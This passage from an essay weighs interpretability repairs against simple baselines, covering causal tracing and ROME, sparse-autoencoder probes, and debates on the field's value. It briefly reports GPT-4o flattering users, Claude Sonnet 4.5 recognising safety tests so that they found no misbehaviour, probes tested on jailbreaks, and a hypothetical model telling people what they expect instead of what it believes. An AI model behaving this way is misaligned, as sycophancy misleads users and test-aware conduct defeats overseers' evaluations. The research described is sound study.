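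Google stopped the app from using the label, which was simpler than either remedy. An engineer promised longer-term fixes, but more than two years later, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that one of those fixes was to remove gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas after eight years, and that Apple's could not either.

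Google blamed its data, as Bob would have. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports the company's explanation that the training set had too few photographs of Black people. Google knew the likely cause and had the means to collect more pictures, which makes the long block more significant. It may have judged that no retrained model would be reliable enough. If a model made this mistake once in a million photographs, it would still make it 1,000 times in a billion. Blocking the label guarantees that users never see the error, which neither editing nor retraining can do, but the app can no longer find gorillas and the classifier may still make the error as often as before.

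### Locating a fact and editing it

Language models provide some of the best evidence on whether knowing a model's internals helps people change it. Most interpretability-driven repairs assume that information should be edited where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

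They located the facts with a method called causal tracing. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers and see how far the probability recovers:

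tracing effect = (p restored − p with noise) / (p original − p with noise)

If the restored probability were 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry much of the information about the fact.

Next, they used ROME, the rank-one editing method for language models, to replace each fact with a false one. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

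They repeated the test with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Even in the most favourable case, always editing the same early-to-middle layers worked better than following the tracing results.

The first result is less striking than it sounds because ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little difference between layers for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits to the last layer worked. But the other tests, including one of whether an edit disturbs similar facts, led to the same conclusion.

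Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The same caution applies to image models. Deleting CLIP's location heads improved performance on Waterbirds, but the best of five random deletions also improved it by a smaller amount.

Some searches for the right component have still been useful. The attribution method of Yang, Akhtar and colleagues usually identified the best layer to edit in ResNets, perhaps because it takes the edit into account, whereas causal tracing measures only where the information is. Hase and colleagues also point out that tracing had been useful for showing which word's representation mattered most when a model recalls a fact. ROME works better on average when it targets that word.

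### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025, two groups tested whether sparse autoencoders help predict a property of a text from a language model's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which uses all the activations. A sparse probe uses a few features from an autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers hoped that these features would match meaningful concepts, so that a probe built on them would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

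Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from a front page. They recognised that a tool can score lower on average and still be useful. For example, if an ordinary probe scores 90 and 80 on two tasks and a sparse autoencoder probe scores 80 and 86, the ordinary probe has the higher average, 85 to 83, but someone who picks the better probe for each task averages 88.

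The researchers therefore used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with sparse probes among the options and once without them. With plenty of training data, they picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. It also did not help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced, although they had expected sparse features to be useful in those conditions. In direct comparisons, sparse probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

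One of their smaller experiments resembles a repair. For three tasks, they had an AI model rank the eight features in a sparse probe by relevance, based on the features' descriptions, and then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top feature slightly raised the score on unfamiliar texts, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They concluded that the third task needed all eight features.

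At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested the probes on new datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. No single feature from a sparse autoencoder could fit even the training set, and although about 20 features together could, they did clearly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on the new data, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

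The DeepMind team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team also cited negative results from other groups on other tasks, and said that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where it beats baselines.

Later work suggests that the features may fall short partly because an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the true features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

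These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against using a model's internals, because a linear probe also uses them. The probe's weights define the kind of direction that P-ClArC removes from an image classifier. Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, argues that a probe should count as an ordinary baseline if its direction is used only for classification. That is reasonable for detecting harmful requests. But a repair such as P-ClArC uses the direction to change the model, so the fact that linear probes beat sparse features is no reason to prefer fine-tuning to P-ClArC.

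### Whether young methods deserve patience

Some researchers reply that it is too early to judge. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to the 113-task study, says future sparse autoencoders may be useful even if current ones aren't. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and that number theory seemed to have no practical use before modern encryption.

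This is a good argument for funding the research, but not for using its methods now. A hospital that has to repair a skin-lesion classifier this month should choose the method that currently works best. The history is also selective, because Potts lists fields that eventually succeeded and leaves out those that stayed obscure.

Patience with the new tools would be easier to justify if they were closing the gap with simple baselines on the same tests. The evidence is incomplete for text-reading heads in CLIP, because newer ways of choosing heads beat Dyslexify but their developers did not compare them with blurring. The DeepMind team says it is hard to tell which flaws of sparse autoencoders are fixable and which are fundamental.

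Some negative results may also underestimate sparse probes. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that the study used the same layer for every task. A few sparse features might easily isolate a concept in another layer, and a poor choice of layer hurts an ordinary probe less because it can combine all the activations. An engineer could avoid this problem by testing several layers and keeping the best. However, the DeepMind team did choose its layer by trying several, and its sparse probes still did worse than ordinary ones.

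### Whether understanding is valuable in itself

Others reject the idea that interpretability is only a means to an end. Potts compares AI researchers who see no need for theory with epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. The computer scientist David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful.

This reply is sound but incomplete. Dyslexify's experiments with attention do help explain how CLIP processes text in images, even if blurring is the better defence. But an explanation offered as science has to meet a different standard, which is that others should be able to test whether it is true.

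*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning the same method finds the same mechanism again. It should also be predictive, meaning people can use it to tell in advance where the model will fail.

An explanation can fit all the available data and still be wrong. Suppose that every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model use masculine words in Spanish and is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model assumes that doctors are men, or it may detect men, in which case its activity would not be a sign of bias. The researcher cannot tell which explanation is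 right from the training data, and needs sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs.

The Waterbirds dataset poses the same problem when the background always matches the bird. A component that responds to every waterbird picture may detect the bird or the water, and finding out which requires pictures that have one without the other. Anyone with enough of these pictures can also retrain the last layer on them. Rigorously checking the explanation may therefore require the same kind of data as the simpler repair, though perhaps fewer examples.

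Lee and colleagues also find that interpretation sometimes fixes problems. In one case they cite, a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays first predicted concepts that doctors had chosen, then used them to assign a grade. When experts corrected the predicted concepts, the grades improved significantly. This required concept labels from experts and a model designed to use them, so it is less helpful for repairing an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues are more pessimistic about steering with sparse features, because the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one.

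### Claims that interpretability has already improved models

Potts disputes the third premise directly. He lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, three of which concern network design:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network's responses to develop a leading ImageNet classifier.
- The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue patterns it has already seen, led to better versions of a rival design called state space models.
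- The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that a network can use for its own calculations, improved vision transformers.

These examples show that interpretability sometimes helps, but they don't refute the claim that it rarely does, because they leave out how many attempts failed. They also concern the design of new networks, and a better architecture is of little help to an engineer who needs to stop a finished classifier from relying on bandages.

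Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, even when it relies on intuition and trial and error. By that definition, Bob's look at the training data might qualify too. The question would then be whether studying a model's components works better than studying its data and mistakes, rather than whether interpretability works.

Potts is more cautious about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to offer there. Earlier that year, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions, without finding which component was responsible.

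Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has since described a promising candidate in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, partly because the model recognised that it was in a test. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that direction. This made the model less likely to treat the evaluation as a test, which made the results more informative.

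The method resembles those that remove an artifact's direction from an image classifier. Nanda stresses its simplicity and says that the field's more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks contributed nothing to it. The example therefore supports working with a model's internals, but not the belief that deeper understanding produces better repairs.

### Faults with no data to retrain on

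Marks accepts that simple methods often win when people have the right data, but he sees most of interpretability's value in cases where they lack it. His example is SHIFT, which can remove a gender bias even when the training biographies contain no counterexamples.

Marks also gives an example relevant to more capable systems, in which an AI model might tell people either what it believes is true or what it expects them to believe is true. If its human trainers can't tell these answers apart, they can't label examples to train on, but the model's internals might still differ between the two.

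This is the strongest of the replies because it identifies a situation in which the usual baselines are unavailable. However, SHIFT's own test turned out to be easier than it looked, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. That method needed no more information than SHIFT did, since a person who can recognise a feature about gender can also list words such as "he" and "she". Marks says this result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, though he thinks the argument for SHIFT still holds.

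Another researcher in the same discussion doubted that the situation would arise much in practice. Interpretability takes considerable effort, which could go into creating the missing data instead. This is often realistic for image classifiers. A short program can write wrong words on any number of pictures, and image generators can put a waterbird on land. As image generators improve, people should be able to make counterexamples for more visual faults.

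Generated images won't fix every fault. A fault may involve a subtle difference in tissue that no generator reproduces accurately, or the generator may have learned the same false association as the classifier. Missing data can also undermine interpretability-driven repairs. Anders and colleagues, for example, had too few pictures of women with collars to estimate the collar direction properly. Marks's argument therefore supports methods that identify components by description, such as SHIFT and the deletion of CLIP's location heads, more than methods that estimate a direction from examples.

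### Finding unknown faults

In the experience of Nanda's team, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when people don't know what is happening in a model, but do worse than simpler methods when people already know which concept they want to detect or change. The DeepMind experiment on harmful requests fits this pattern. The sparse probes did worse than ordinary probes, but their features quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training texts, such as whether a text ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which may have improved the ordinary probes as well.

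If Nanda is right, these tools should help more with diagnosis than with repair, because a repair starts once someone knows the fault. Even for diagnosis, their advantage is uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse features to find spurious correlations and bad labels, then got similar results with simple baselines. The DeepMind team thinks it could plausibly have found the formatting differences without sparse autoencoders, given more time. The tools may still be worth using if they save that time, but checking this would require comparing hours as well as accuracy.

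### Beating baselines as a test of success

Several groups now want to build the critics' standard into the research itself. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability partly by the decisions and changes it makes possible. For a method that changes a model's output, they ask four things:

- Does it beat standard methods such as prompting or fine-tuning?
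- Do the components it identifies really cause the behaviour?
- Does it work on other models and other data?
- Does it leave unrelated abilities intact?

Whether a repair works and whether it beats simpler methods are separate questions. Dyslexify, for example, works on several CLIP models, but it performs worse than blurring and makes the models worse at reading text. Comparing it only with other ways of choosing attention heads would hide the fact that blurring performs better.

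Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page with a comic song about the dispute, mentions a later paper arguing that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. A shared benchmark at least lets both sides compare methods using the same measurements.

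Success on a task does not show that the explanation behind a method is true. Orgad and colleagues list edits based on treating layers as memories, including ROME, among the field's successes. Yet ROME works well in layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact being edited. Brown and colleagues raised a similar doubt about rank-one edits to image classifiers. Researchers who want credit for both the repair and the explanation need a strong baseline and the controls that Lee and colleagues ask for.

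Nanda's team has changed how it works in a similar way. It starts from a long-term goal, such as preventing future models from recognising tests, and picks a proxy task, which can be measured today and should track progress towards that goal. Members may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they aim to check their findings on an objective task. If they can't confirm them, they try another approach or problem.

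Critics of this pragmatic programme fear that researchers will focus on raising scores instead of understanding models. Interpretability researchers must study a model's internals, yet they compete with methods that skip this work. On this view, projects will survive if they raise a score, whether or not they explain anything, and the programme may end up with slower methods than plain engineering and shallower explanations than basic science.

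The danger is real for slow research whose use nobody can foresee, and two weeks is a short time to understand a neural network. But neither proposal imposes the test on everything, and Orgad and colleagues say explicitly that exploratory work needn't have an immediate use. The concern is also weaker for repairs, because anyone who offers a repair is already claiming to make the model work better. Comparing the repair with blurring or retraining tests that claim, and researchers can still study the text-reading heads for other reasons.

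A badly chosen proxy could do more damage. A team that scored repairs only by accuracy on ordinary photographs would have missed CLIP's loss of reading ability, and one that tested only on Waterbirds might develop methods that work on little else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between proxy tasks and real goals among the field's open problems, along with the question of when anyone needs a mechanistic understanding.
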